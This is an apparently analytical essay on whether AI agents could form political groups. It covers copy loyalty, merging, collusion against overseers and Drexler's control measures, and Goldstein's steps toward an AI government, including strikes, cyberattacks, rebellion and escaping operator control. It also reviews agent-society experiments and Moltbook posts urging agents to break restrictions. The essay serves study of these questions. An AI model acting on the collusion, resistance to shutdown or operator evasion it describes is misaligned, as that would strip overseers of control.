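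The argument does not depend on copying human brains, and Shulman (2010) applied it to copied software in general in an Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. Today's language models already meet some of the conditions, since operators start instances from the same weights and routinely end them after short tasks. But the competitive pressure is different, because developers and customers choose which models to run, and instances do not rent their own computers out of their wages. Developers and customers have little reason to choose models that are loyal to their own copies.

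The economist Robin Hanson replied to the paper in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He pointed out that species and firms achieve a good deal of loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one. Parts of a large system adapt to local circumstances, and their values may change as they do. Resetting every copy to one saved state prevents this but erases what the copies have learned, and it may be hard to merge the minds of copies that have become good at different jobs. Agents with identical values can still coordinate badly, as the collisions over coloured balls illustrate. Hanson thought that property, contracts and trade could secure most of the gains Shulman described while sacrificing less.

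*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), a forecast of a society of emulations, still gives copies a large role in politics. In this forecast, all the copies of one original human form a clan, and they trust one another more than people trust their families or identical twins. Clans therefore handle finance, legal liability and labour negotiations for their members. But firms and cities contain members of many clans, so they have to guard against members favouring their own clans, and shifting coalitions of clans may dominate their politics. If AI models followed this pattern, politics would take place between models, or families of models, instead of between instances.

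### Merging instead of governing

Agents with different aims could also avoid politics by replacing those aims with a joint one. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, compared two AIs to two companies that can either trade or merge. Trading requires the companies to bargain and enforce contracts, while merging avoids some of this work but requires them to make sure that managers and employees act in the company's interest. Dai thought AIs could avoid both problems by building a third AI and handing over all their assets to it. The new AI would maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, which are numerical scores for how much each AI values every outcome. They would need to check it only once, while building it.

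Suppose the two AIs, A and B, can carry out only one of three projects:

| Project | Value to A | Value to B | Score with equal weights | Score with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's favourite | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| B's favourite | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Compromise | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

With equal weights, the merged AI chooses the compromise and has no reason to cheat afterwards, because it has no favourite of its own. But if A's weight is above 0.7, the merged AI chooses A's favourite. Merging can therefore solve the problem of keeping an agreement, but A and B must still bargain over the weights.

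Dai suggested that a society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single agent. Minds that could not merge might rewrite their own goals to match, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. That process could stop at two groups, because no third party would be left to verify a further change.

In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai questioned Hanson's argument that people could live safely alongside far more capable machines if both relied on the same law to keep the peace. Dai argued that AIs that could merge would not need law among themselves, and so would have no reason of their own to preserve it. Dai also suggested that an AI that humans can shut down or alter may be unable to merge with one that they can't, so developers who insisted on that control might leave their systems at a disadvantage.

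Current AI systems are a long way from being able to merge into a shared successor. Language models do not have a list of utilities that someone could read and average, and nobody can reliably verify what a new model will pursue. The agents would also need the freedom to build the successor and give it their assets. If they did merge, they would be a single agent, so there would be no political group.

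### Collusion among diverse systems

Agents that cannot merge might still collude against the people who oversee them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that designers can make this very difficult. Collusion is easiest among a few similar agents that can communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly and see what the others do. It is also easier if the plan can survive a few defectors. Drexler would therefore use many different systems with conflicting objectives, restrict which of them can communicate, and have them make single decisions with no memory of earlier ones. Some systems would propose plans, and others would look for faults in them.

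For example, suppose 20 critics review a deceptive plan, any one of them can expose it, and each has a 90% chance of keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the plan gets past them about 12% of the time. If they are copies that always decide alike, it gets past them 90% of the time, the same as with a single critic.

Independent critics may be hard to get. Yuan and colleagues cite evidence that even models from different families produce strikingly similar outputs, so buying from several developers may provide less diversity than it seems to. Drexler's measures are meant to prevent agents from identifying a plan they all prefer and trusting one another to carry it out. Another common objection, that highly capable agents would find a way to cooperate if they all stood to gain, assumes that they could do both.

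His argument is about what designers can achieve if they try. A company that runs a thousand instances of one model in a shared workspace, with a common record of their work, has created several of the conditions he warns about. It has good commercial reasons to create them, because they also make honest teamwork easier.

### Monitoring and protection

The earlier case for leaders depended partly on how hard it is for members to watch one another. AI agents may find this easier than people do, which would weaken the case for a specialised enforcer. In *Avalon-M1*, every agent can read the full record of any teammate's work. Reading takes time, and a written record of reasoning does not always reveal what caused an action, but shirking would still be harder to hide than in most human workplaces.

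AI agents also differ in their need for protection, because they usually have a common power over them and Hobbes's people did not. An operator can stop an agent, take away its access or settle a dispute between two instances by editing their instructions. When agents work for different companies, the companies can settle disputes through contracts and courts. Agents would need a protector of their own only if operators lost control of them or failed to protect them from each other, or if the agents wanted protection from the operators.

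### Agents that do not last

People build institutions partly because they expect to live under them, but an agent that ends with its task has no such reason. Cooperation in the repeated game described earlier required at least a one-in-four chance of another round, and an agent on its final task has no chance of one.

Work that one agent passes to the next can change this. Suppose an agent could spend 6 minutes writing notes that would cut each successor's reading time from 12 minutes to 2. An agent that cares only about its own task will not write them, but one that cares about the project has reason to, because the notes save more time than they take once a single successor has used them, and a net 94 minutes after ten. The agents in *Avalon-M1* have a shared archive for plans and research notes, which would let a practice outlast whoever started it, at least until the project ended. The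 paper warns that long-term objectives could give groups more reason to keep themselves going, which might make them hard to shut down.

The short-lived copies in Hanson's forecast, which he calls "spurs", are a more extreme case. They do most of the work in the society he describes and typically last no longer than a working day. They still have a stake in the future through their clan, because they see their own ending as something like forgetting part of a life. An AI agent might think of its successors in the same way, or it might not care about them. Developers could influence this by choosing whether to reward a model for the results of one task or of a whole project.

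### Goldstein's path to an AI government

Despite these obstacles, AI systems might still form their own government by the steps Goldstein describes, from strikes to taxes. He considers systems much more capable than today's, with roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with ours and the ability to reason strategically. Their police forces would at first protect them from rogue humans and rogue AIs, and could grow strong enough to resist a small state. He suggests online polls for voting, cryptocurrency for pooling money without a human government's help, and cyberattacks to punish members that refuse to comply.

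The steps depend to different degrees on things that current agents mostly lack:

| Step | Property | Lasting identity | Freedom from operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | Not needed | Not needed | Enough to survive attempts to replace the strikers |
| Shared research | Needed, or at least control of a budget | Needed, unless agents care about their successors | Enough to choose what to spend on |
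| Voting | Not needed | Needed, to settle who can vote | Enough to act on the result |
| Police force | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Taxes | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| AI corporation | Held by the company | Supplied by the company | Needed, from human owners and directors |

A strike is the easiest step, but it would work differently for artificial agents because an operator can delete an instance and start another in seconds, whereas employers find it difficult to replace a whole human workforce. If the strikers' reason for refusing came from the model itself, however, the replacements would probably refuse too. The operator would then have to retrain the model or switch to a different one.

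Voting requires the agents to decide who counts as a voter. Under a rule of one vote per instance, an agent that could start a hundred copies of itself could outvote 99 opponents. Hanson foresees the same problem for emulations. He suggests weighting votes by how fast each emulation runs, which would require intrusive monitoring.

Goldstein also suggests a quicker route through very large AI corporations, which could rival states if they controlled enough resources and consistently protected the interests of AI systems. This route avoids two difficulties, because a company can own property and outlast everyone who works for it. But its human owners could dismiss the management or sell the computers, so it would become a government for AI systems only if those owners lost control or agreed.

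Police and taxes are the hardest steps because they require everything in the table. They would also be hard to hide, since an agent that launched cyberattacks on tax evaders would be attacking somebody's systems. Operators could interrupt the process at almost any earlier stage if they noticed it and were willing to give up the agents' work.

Goldstein also considers a guerrilla war, which would not require AI systems to have a government first. Most wars today are civil wars, and AI systems within existing countries might rebel if they had few rights, as an oppressed ethnic group might. He expects the danger to be greatest in countries with weak political institutions, where a successful rebellion could create an AI state.

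This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that AI systems could not fight without a state. It shows that they could fight without taxes or voting, but they would still need to be free of their operators. Human guerrillas can hide in forests and live on food from sympathetic villages, but AI guerrillas would need computers and electricity, which somebody would have to supply, willingly or not.

Human decisions would also matter. Goldstein contrasts three futures: people in effect enslave AI systems, gradually grant them legal protections, or set up a democratic AI government to make war less likely. Like the designed groups described earlier, such a government would not be evidence that AI systems form states on their own.

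### Is this anthropomorphism?

A critic might say that the argument projects human habits onto software. Strikes, clans and police forces come from human history, and an agent that uses such words may only be repeating what it learned from human text. This objection is partly right, because a model trained on minutes, manifestos and company handbooks can write a convincing constitution even when no agents are governed by one.

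But learned language can organise behaviour. Suppose one agent writes, "As team leader, I'm assigning you the tests," and another replies, "Understood." If the second agent then drops a half-finished build and starts testing, the first has really assigned work, wherever it learned the phrase. The exchange was only imitation if the second agent carries on with what it was doing. People also learn from others what a treasurer is, but someone who controls the only account with money in it is still a treasurer.

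One way to tell the difference is to change the labels and see whether the agents work differently. In the experiment with the coloured balls, adding the label "Leader" changed nothing, so it was an empty title. The same label became useful once the agents had a way to connect it with a share of the task. Researchers could also remove an agent's title but keep its permissions, or give the title to another agent, and see whom the others follow.

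Anthropomorphism can also lead us to underestimate AI agents. People can't copy a trained colleague, reset an inspector's memory or combine two sets of goals into one successor. An observer who looked only for presidents and parliaments might overlook a political group made up of a thousand instances that read the same file at startup and follow its instructions.

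## Experiments with constructed societies of AI agents

Researchers can test parts of the argument about groups by building a small society of AI agents. They choose the rules, let the agents act, and run the society again with one rule changed, which nobody can do with a real society. But if the researchers assign agents to families, the results will include families, so for each experiment we have to separate what the researchers built in from what the agents added.

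Two simulations from 2024 made such societies popular. In *Project Sid*, the company Altera placed groups of ten to more than a thousand agents in the video game Minecraft, where they took up different occupations and voted on changes to a tax law. In *Artificial Leviathan*, by Gordon Dai, Weijia Zhang and colleagues, agents farmed, traded with and robbed one another until they accepted a sovereign, as Hobbes said people would. However, Altera had supplied the tax law, and the models in *Artificial Leviathan* had almost certainly learned about Hobbes in training. Later experiments have been narrower, which makes it easier to tell what produced their results.

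### Conventions without a leader

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested whether agents would settle on a shared convention if nobody proposed one to the whole group. They paired agents at random in populations of 24 to 200. Each agent in a pair chose a name, such as a letter of the alphabet, from the same list. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't, and then saw each other's choice. Each agent remembered only its last few encounters, and its prompt did not mention a larger population. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama.

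The populations came to agree on a single name, which can happen without a leader. Suppose that 14 of 24 agents use Q and 10 use M. An agent that uses Q matches 13 of its 23 possible partners, so it succeeds 57% of the time, while one that uses M succeeds 39% of the time. If agents tend to switch after failures, more will move to Q than away from it, and each switch to Q makes Q more likely to succeed.

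Individual agents often had no preference between two names on their first choice, yet populations settled on one name far more often than the other. A small asymmetry in how agents respond to success and failure can produce this bias once many agents interact. So a developer who finds no bias in a single agent can't assume that a population of its copies will have none.

The researchers then added agents that always used a rival name, however often it failed. Once there were enough of them, the rest of the population abandoned the old convention. The number needed depended on the model and on how strong the old convention was. The committed agents succeeded through persistence alone, as they could not punish anyone and did not argue for their choice.

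The agents reached agreement using a list of names and a reward for matching that the experimenters supplied. This is a coordination game like the earlier example of two agents marking files, so it provides little evidence about whether agents would contribute to a shared project.

### Do agents settle into roles?

*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* reports that a stable division of labour can also emerge among agents. In this simulation, 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 produced three kinds of goods over 30 rounds. The researchers put twelve agents into two families of six and left the other six without relatives. In each round, an algorithm sorted the agents into communities, based largely on how close they felt to one another. Members could make speeches and propose work plans for themselves and up to three others. Each agent then decided how to divide its own time, and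 the community pooled its goods and shared them out according to its members' preferences.

In one version, all agents started with equal skill at producing each good. In the other, each family was better at one good, and the agents without relatives were better at the third. The researchers ran each version five times. They report that the division of labour settled at 0.972 with equal skills and 0.985 with complementary ones, where 1 is the maximum.

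These scores are cosine similarities, which compare the proportions of two lists of numbers. The paper gives two conflicting definitions of its score. One compares an agent's skills with what it produces and the other compares them with what it wants to consume, but neither compares one agent's work with another's.

This matters because working on a good also raises an agent's skill at producing it. Consider two agents that start with a skill of 2 in each good and want all three goods equally. One divides its time evenly for 30 rounds, and the other works on a single good throughout:

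| How the agent spends its time | Skills after 30 rounds | Production compared with skills | Wants compared with skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally on all three goods | 12, 12, 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Entirely on one good | 32, 2, 2 | 0.996 | 0.65 |

The agent that does a bit of everything gets the higher score under both definitions. A society of 18 such agents would score a perfect 1 without any division of labour. The score almost stopped changing from round to round, which shows that the agents' habits became stable but not that they took on different roles. The result therefore gives little support to the earlier suggestion that equally skilled agents would specialise without being told to.

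As a control, the researchers removed the parts of the program that had agents interpret one another's actions, judge them morally and track social ties. The score hardly changed, rising from 0.971 to 0.979. The paper concludes that stable specialisation comes mostly from the language model itself. But the result would look the same if the score were insensitive to the agents' social life.

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, comes to a very different conclusion about roles. She ran about 25,000 tasks with eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. The tasks ranged from checking the security of a piece of software to resolving a conflict between a company's chief executive, lawyers and finance director. Another language model graded the answers on a scale from 0.25 to 1. The main comparison was between four ways of arranging the work, which she first tested with eight agents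 running on GPT-4.1-mini:

| Arrangement | How agents get their roles | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles to the others | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Agents take turns in a fixed order, see the finished work of those before them, and choose a role or sit out | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | All agents announce an intended role, then make a final choice | 0.510 |
| Shared | All agents choose at once, knowing only the roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 |

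The agents with the most freedom did worst, because they chose roles at the same time and duplicated one another's. The copies that collided over coloured balls had the same problem. The sequential arrangement avoids this duplication without a coordinator, since each agent can see what remains to be done. It also did better than groups with a coordinator when 16 agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (grades of 0.875 and 0.767), and the gap was similar for two open-source models.

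Agents in these groups changed roles instead of settling into a few permanent ones. In ten tasks, 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 115 different role names. Across the experiments, groups of eight produced 5,006 role names and groups of 64 produced 5,010, about half of which appeared only once. The number of names probably exaggerates how much the work varied, because an "application security analyst" and a "software security reviewer" may do the same job.

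The difference between the two studies probably comes more from the agents' circumstances than from their character. In the simulation with families, the same three goods are needed in every round. An agent that works on one good for ten rounds raises its skill from 2 to 12, which more than doubles what it can produce in the same time, and it loses that advantage if it switches to another good. Dochkina's agents faced a new task each time, and an architect could become an analyst without losing any such advantage.

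In other experiments in her paper, agents built up skill profiles and received subtasks that suited them. Roles were then much more stable, with an index of 0.75 in groups of 4 and 0.91 in groups of 64. These figures should be treated with caution, because the paper elsewhere gives the same two numbers as the share of role names that were unique. But the increase in stability fits the theory of specialisation, in which practice makes it worthwhile to keep to one kind of work. We should expect lasting roles among AI agents that carry something from one task to the next, such as notes or access to a database, and temporary roles among agents that start afresh.

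On simple tasks, groups of 256 agents did no better than groups of 64, and about 45% of the agents in the larger groups had nothing useful to do and sat out. A group that can make more copies of its agents may therefore have no use for the extra copies.

### Layers without commanders

Dochkina found that the number of layers in the agents' hierarchy rose only from one to two as groups grew from 4 agents to 64. In the experiments with accumulated skills, it stayed at one. We might expect more growth if agents needed a hierarchy to manage large numbers. Harder tasks slightly raised the average number of layers, from 1.22 for the simplest to 1.56 for the hardest.

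These layers show dependence but need not involve command, since an agent can build on a colleague's analysis without the colleague having any say in what it does. Dochkina also removed the best-connected agent from groups of 32, and the quality of their work recovered within one iteration. The groups didn't collapse without that agent, but this doesn't rule out a chain of command, since a company might recover as quickly from losing its chief executive.

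Whether agents did better when they chose their own roles depended on the model. In groups of eight, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with chosen roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 and 0.574 respectively. Dochkina attributes this partly to how well a model can judge its own competence, since Claude agents sat out 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 agents only 0.8%. The differences in quality are small, and two models are too few to establish how capable a model must be to benefit from choosing roles. But if she is right, experiments with weak models will tend to overstate how much agents need someone to organise them.

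*From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (Mao and Tino, 2026) describes a much simpler simulation that produces strong hierarchies, but only if the agents differ enough. The agents follow fixed rules and have no language model, so they can't be imitating human writing. Each agent inherits an ability score, mostly from its abler parent, with an occasional random change. Agents gather food in threes, and each time one of the three becomes the speaker, whom the other two follow. Abler agents are more likely to become speakers, receive larger shares of the food and reproduce more successfully.

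After 30,000 steps, Mao and Tino scored how neatly the record of who had followed whom fell into layers, from 0 for perfect layers to about 1 for no order. They ran each setting 20 times. The average agent started with an ability of 100. When random changes in ability were typically 0.1 or less, the score stayed above 0.9 and no stable hierarchy formed. When the changes were typically 1 or more, the score fell reliably, to 0.31 in one example. Initial differences between agents had less effect, mainly on the early stages.

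The rule for choosing a speaker helps to explain this. An agent's odds of being chosen rise exponentially with its ability. If, for illustration, each extra point of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7, an agent with an ability of 101 will be chosen 58% of the time when the other two have 100. An agent with 100.1 will be chosen only 36% of the time, barely more than the one-third expected by chance. Small changes in ability therefore leave nearly everyone with an equal chance of leading, while larger changes let a few agents lead repeatedly.

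The layers emerged in the sense that nobody assigned ranks to the agents, but the designers had already decided that ability would bring influence, food and offspring. Among identical copies under the same rules, chance would decide which ranked highest at any time. If this model applies to AI agents, hierarchy is more likely in groups that mix strong and weak models than among instances of one model, and even then only if the weaker agents have some reason to follow the stronger ones.

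### Proposals and titles

In a society of language models, an agent might gain influence simply by telling others what to do. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* measures an agent's authority by how closely other agents' final decisions matched the plans it had proposed for them. Authority remained unequal throughout the 30 rounds, and the agents that made the most proposals had the most authority. Agents that made one standard deviation more proposals had about 0.8 more authority, whether the agents started with equal or complementary skills. More elaborate speeches or greater accumulated wealth made no clear difference.

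The connection between making proposals and authority scores does not show that an agent can lead a group by continually making suggestions. Part of the connection is guaranteed, because an agent that made no proposals to others received an authority score of zero by definition. Agents could also see each other's earlier speeches and proposals. If B announces that it will work on food and A then proposes that B do so, A will score well without having influenced anyone. To measure influence, the researchers would have needed to withhold some proposals at random and see whether the recipients acted differently.

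Even if the proposals changed what other agents did, the agents that made them would be coordinators, not leaders, because nobody had to follow a proposal.

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) comes closer to testing whether agents defer to a position. It adapted a 1972 experiment in which members of the US Air Force judged whether a pattern contained more black or more white. Each believed that their partner had a different rank, and people tended to defer more to a partner of higher rank, although rank had nothing to do with the task. In the 2026 version, two agents rated how positive a film review was, learned about each other's supposed expertise, saw each other's rating, and could then revise their own. An agent counted as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's. Each condition had about 500 trials.

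| Pair | First agent defers | Second agent defers |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, equal labels | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| Two copies, first senior and second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo, no labels | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano senior, GPT-3.5-turbo junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano junior, GPT-3.5-turbo senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

Labels created a large difference between two copies of the same model, but the prompts also stated whose judgement should take precedence. In a pilot that described only credentials and experience, the difference was 6 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. The "junior" agents may therefore have been obeying the experimenter's instruction to give weight to their partner's view, rather than deferring to the partner. In the experiment with the coloured balls, the word "Leader" came with no such instruction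 and had no effect.

The results for mixed pairs are harder to interpret. Barkett argues that differences in ability outweigh labels, because GPT-3.5-turbo deferred about three quarters of the time whatever its title. But the more capable GPT-4.1-nano deferred just as often when neither had a title, so ability alone produced no hierarchy between them. A simpler explanation for the high rates is that an agent can only move towards a partner that disagrees with it, and two different models will probably disagree about a review more often than two copies of the same model. Titles had their clearest effect in the mixed pairs on GPT-4.1-nano, which deferred less often when it was senior.

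Each pair of agents met only once, so these were not lasting hierarchies. The results still suggest that a company could get one agent to follow another by adding a sentence to their prompts. An agent that could write to another agent's prompt might be able to do the same.

### Commands that outlast their authors

Most of these experiments end before the agents need an institution. *TerraLingua* (2026), from researchers at the Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, is a simulated world in which agents have limited lifespans and need food to survive. The agents, which run on models including DeepSeek and GPT-5.1, can move around a grid, give energy to nearby agents or take it from them, and use energy to create offspring with similar personalities. They can also leave written notices that others can read, edit, carry away or destroy. A notice can last indefinitely, so a rule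 written on one can remain after its author dies.

Some notices clearly changed what other agents did. One agent left markers along a path, and others used them to find their way and gather food. In another case, notes about first encounters led to proposals to cooperate, then to a written protocol for sharing energy, and finally to a detailed plan that drew on other agents' maps of food. The researchers had given the agents a way to leave text behind and a reason to care about energy, but had not told them to build such a system.

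One run also produced what looks like a struggle over who was in charge. At step 2,603, a notice ordered all agents to report to a certain location and threatened "decisive action" against those that did not. A second notice soon named two such "command hubs". A series of notices then declared the agents' independence and urged them to set their own goals, and one notice called mandates outdated. At step 2,790, another notice threatened to destroy anyone who collaborated without authorisation.

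Agents may have been able to carry out these threats. They die when they run out of energy, so a group could have killed an offender by repeatedly taking energy from it. But the notices amounted to government only if they changed what agents did, such as by leading agents to give up nearby food to report to a hub, or if agents lost energy because they stayed away. Agents also see locations relative to their own position, so the same coordinates could lead to different places depending on where a notice was posted, unless the agents had agreed on a fixed starting point.

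Reading thousands of steps of such records would take a person a long time, so the researchers used a language model. This "AI Anthropologist" labels the behaviour of individuals, groups and notices without affecting the simulation. It classified some of what it read as cooperative norms, division of labour and attempts at governance. The researchers chose the labels after looking at some early runs and then kept them fixed, which makes comparisons fairer. But the model was trained on the same kind of human writing as the agents, and it may label something a government only because an agent has written a mandate.

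### Rival groups

The evidence on conflict between groups of AI agents is thin. The two families in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* are a mild example of agents favouring their own group. When agents had equal skills, 34.2% of proposals stayed within a family and 6.9% went from one family to the other. Another 34.3% went from family members to agents without relatives, so family members did not ignore outsiders altogether.

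The researchers had built much of this pattern into the rules. They told the agents who their relatives were and set how close they felt to one another at the start. The simulation also used closeness to link agents into communities. Two agents that felt as close as possible had an average chance of 55% of being linked, while two that felt as distant as possible had a chance of 15%. Agents could send proposals only within their community, so members of different families may have exchanged few proposals because they seldom had the chance, not because they disliked one another.

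When the researchers removed the agents' emotional, moral and social judgements, proposals between families fell further, to 0.7%, and the share of plans that agents made only for themselves rose from 56% to 86%. So these judgements seem to have made the agents more sociable, even towards the other family, which we would not expect if they had caused a feud.

The two families also had nothing to fight about, because neither could take the other's goods or gain from the other's losses. One family did end up better off, with an average total benefit of 51.0 compared with 42.4, although both started with the same skills. But the agents' preferences were random, which makes some needs easier to satisfy than others, so we don't need exploitation to explain the gap.

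The notices in *TerraLingua* are more interesting in this respect because nobody divided the agents into supporters of command and supporters of independence. If the two kinds of notice came from separate groups of agents, those groups would be close to factions, but the texts alone don't establish that they did. A few prolific agents could have written all of the notices, and an agent that read one manifesto may have answered with another because that is how such documents usually continue.

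Researchers have also tested whether AI systems favour one another over people. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had language models choose between pairs of products, research papers or films, with one option described by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the option with the machine-written description more often than human raters did. This could put people at a disadvantage if AI agents come to make purchases or select job applicants. But the models were responding to how the descriptions were written, and the author's identity may have played no part in their choices. It would be group loyalty if a model favoured the same text more when it was attributed to an AI than when it was attributed to a person.

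### The limits of simulated societies

Prompts may account for much of the apparent social behaviour, as they did when Barkett replaced credentials with explicit authority. Other simulations give their agents families, personalities, levels of trust or a mission.

Training on human text is harder to deal with. Barkett points out that his models were almost certainly trained on descriptions of the experiment he adapted. He suggests training a model on text without any social psychology, or setting up situations in which published findings would lead a model to the wrong prediction. Where the agents' habits come from may matter little for predicting what they do, but it matters a great deal for the general argument about rational agents. If agents in a simulated state of nature establish a sovereign because they were trained on Hobbes, the result is weak evidence for his argument.

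The experiments use a narrow range of models, most of them small or old. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini are far less capable than the systems companies were releasing in 2026. Agreement between models can also be weaker evidence than it seems. In its main comparison of models, *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* reports identical figures for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini on every measure where both have a number. Two different models are very unlikely to match so precisely, and the paper doesn't explain why they do. Without an explanation, it is safer not to count the two sets of results as separate confirmations.

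Thirty rounds are also too few to show whether an office survives the agent that created it, though they are enough for a habit to form. Most of the agents had little to lose except points, and in most of these societies they couldn't punish one another. The experiments therefore provide much more evidence about conventions and roles than about binding decisions and enforcement.

A better test would let agents write their own rules and then make those rules burdensome to follow. For example, an agent might have to give a tenth of its budget to a common fund, which only the other agents could collect. The researchers would replace the agents a few at a time until none of the founders remained, and run a second society in which new agents could not read the old rules. If agents in the first society kept contributing and those in the second stopped, the rules would be serving some of the functions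 of a government.

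## What agents do on open platforms

In the experiments, researchers decided what the agents would trade, whom they would meet and when the society would end. Two open platforms leave more of these decisions to the agents. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. In the AI Village, agents from rival developers work on open-ended goals, often for weeks at a time. People still have a lot of influence on both, since they write the instructions for Moltbook's agents and set most of the Village's goals.

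### Who is behind a Moltbook account?

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit. Agents write in topic-based forums called "submolts", comment and vote on posts, and build a reputation score. People can read the site but can't post on it directly. They set up an agent with OpenClaw, a program for running AI assistants, and the agent connects to the site. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), most of these agents have other work, such as writing code or managing someone's affairs.

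An agent's posts depend partly on what its owner told it to do. One owner might write "join in if something interests you" and another "found a religion and recruit members", but readers of Moltbook see only the posts. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) cites an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook could not check whether an agent was acting on its own. Only about 185,000 agents posted or commented in the first eight months.

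*Agents in the Wild* (2026) covers nine days around the launch, when 27,269 agents produced 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. Activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. Zhang, Mei and colleagues take this as a sign that people were running most agents interactively, but it could also mean that many agents ran on computers that their owners switched off at night. There is better evidence that some accounts had the same owner. About 13.7% of agents showed signs of this, such as identical posts or names that differed only by a number. In one series, 141 accounts were called "coalition_node" followed by a number. The name suggests an alliance, but one person with a short script could have created all of them.

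### A hundred thousand mentions of government

Zhang and colleagues report that the agents "spontaneously" developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. They measured this by searching the posts and comments for keywords associated with ten themes, and counted 99,952 mentions of governance and 99,379 of the economy.

A keyword search can show what agents write about, but not whether they govern themselves. The comment "we should vote on a constitution" could count towards the total even if nobody voted, and so could a complaint about a human election. Repetition also inflates such counts. More than half of the comments were exact copies of others, and the most common one appeared 10,637 times. A comment copied that often would make up a tenth of the total if it contained a governance keyword. As with the notices in *TerraLingua*, the test is whether a rule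 changed what agents did, for example by leading one to give up a forum name after losing a vote.

The researchers found 50 religion-related forums. The most notable was devoted to "Crustafarianism", which had five tenets, a lobster god and a doctrine about preserving memory by backing up the file that describes an agent's character. Its forum had 153 posts and 51 subscribers, who made up fewer than one in 500 of the agents in the data. Some subscribers may have backed up their files because of the doctrine, but here too the post count doesn't show whether any did.

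Some of the most popular posts were hostile to humans or urged agents to break free of their restrictions. One called "NUCLEAR WAR" had a score of 730,718, almost 27 times the number of agents in the data, so the score can't represent one vote from each active agent. Another post described a flaw in the voting system and included a program that sent 50 votes at once. Three of the four highest-scoring posts came from accounts that ranked second, third and fourth by number of comments. The high scores look more like promotion by a few operators than widespread support among agents. The researchers classified 13,644 posts as pro-human and only 646 as anti-human, although these counts also relied on keywords.

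### Talking past one another

Zhang and colleagues are sceptical about how social the agents were, and describe an "illusion of sociality". Of all comments, 88.8% were direct replies to a post, and only 0.09% were two or more levels below those. Agents replied to each other in 3,083 pairs, while in 142,899 pairs only one agent replied to the other. Half of the forums that received any posts were active for less than two hours.

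These figures are evidence against a functioning society, but they may be a poor guide to how an ordinary agent behaves. The ten most active accounts wrote nearly half of all the comments, and one of them wrote 31,740. An account that comments on thousands of agents' posts creates thousands of one-way pairs, even if all the other agents are conversing with one another. It would help to recalculate the figures without these ten accounts.

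The paper's claim that agents that talk most about consciousness "interact least" is also too strong. Agents in the top quarter for such language averaged 22 partners, fewer than the 35 in the quarter below but more than the 18 for those that used it least.

Later data confirm that the conversations were shallow. De Marzo and colleagues followed the site until October 2026 and found that the longest chain of replies in a busy discussion was typically three comments, counting the first reply to the post. A discussion with ten times as many comments was about 13 times as wide but only 1.3 times as deep. Their analysis of depth leaves out discussions with 100 or more comments, which contain about 62% of all comments on the site, so it could have missed longer exchanges.

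They also found patterns familiar from human social media, such as a few posts attracting most of the attention and interest fading quickly. These similarities are weak evidence that the agents form a society, because a site that puts popular posts at the top could produce them even if its users took no interest in one another.

The longer record also gives reason to doubt that the platform was a "stable society" from the fifth day onwards, as Zhang and colleagues concluded from data that ended on the ninth day. De Marzo and colleagues report that weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%.

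The best evidence on the other side comes from *MoltNet*, in which Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. They found that agents responded strongly to social rewards, and adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities. Conversation could still be shallow, since an agent can learn a forum's style from its popular posts without replying to anyone. The findings suggest that Moltbook has real conventions, but the site's sanctions are mild. An agent that is criticised or has its post voted down can carry on posting.

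*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether Moltbook is a thin imitation of human social media or agents have a social life very different from ours. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because agents could coordinate through a shared file without conversing. If they did, we would expect effects outside the conversation, such as completed joint work, but posting statistics provide no evidence of these.

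Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a four-week project in which 239 agents represented human participants. The agents discussed a constitution in only 469 public posts, but they also used a community treasury to fund proposals ranging from filament for 3D printers to a bucket hat. The treasury gave them a working institution, though they did not create it themselves.

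### The AI Village

The AI Village is a much smaller group that can be observed more closely. The charity AI Digest started it in April 2025 with four agents. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account in the magazine Asterisk, describes a group of 27. Each agent runs on a different model, has its own computer and communicates with the others through group chat, email and shared documents.

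The agents carry written memories from one goal to the next. This gives them the lasting identity that most instances lack, although they have to shorten their notes as these pile up. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* says that the organisers typically send a message at the start of a goal and one to four more during the week. The public could also write in the chat until the summer of 2025.

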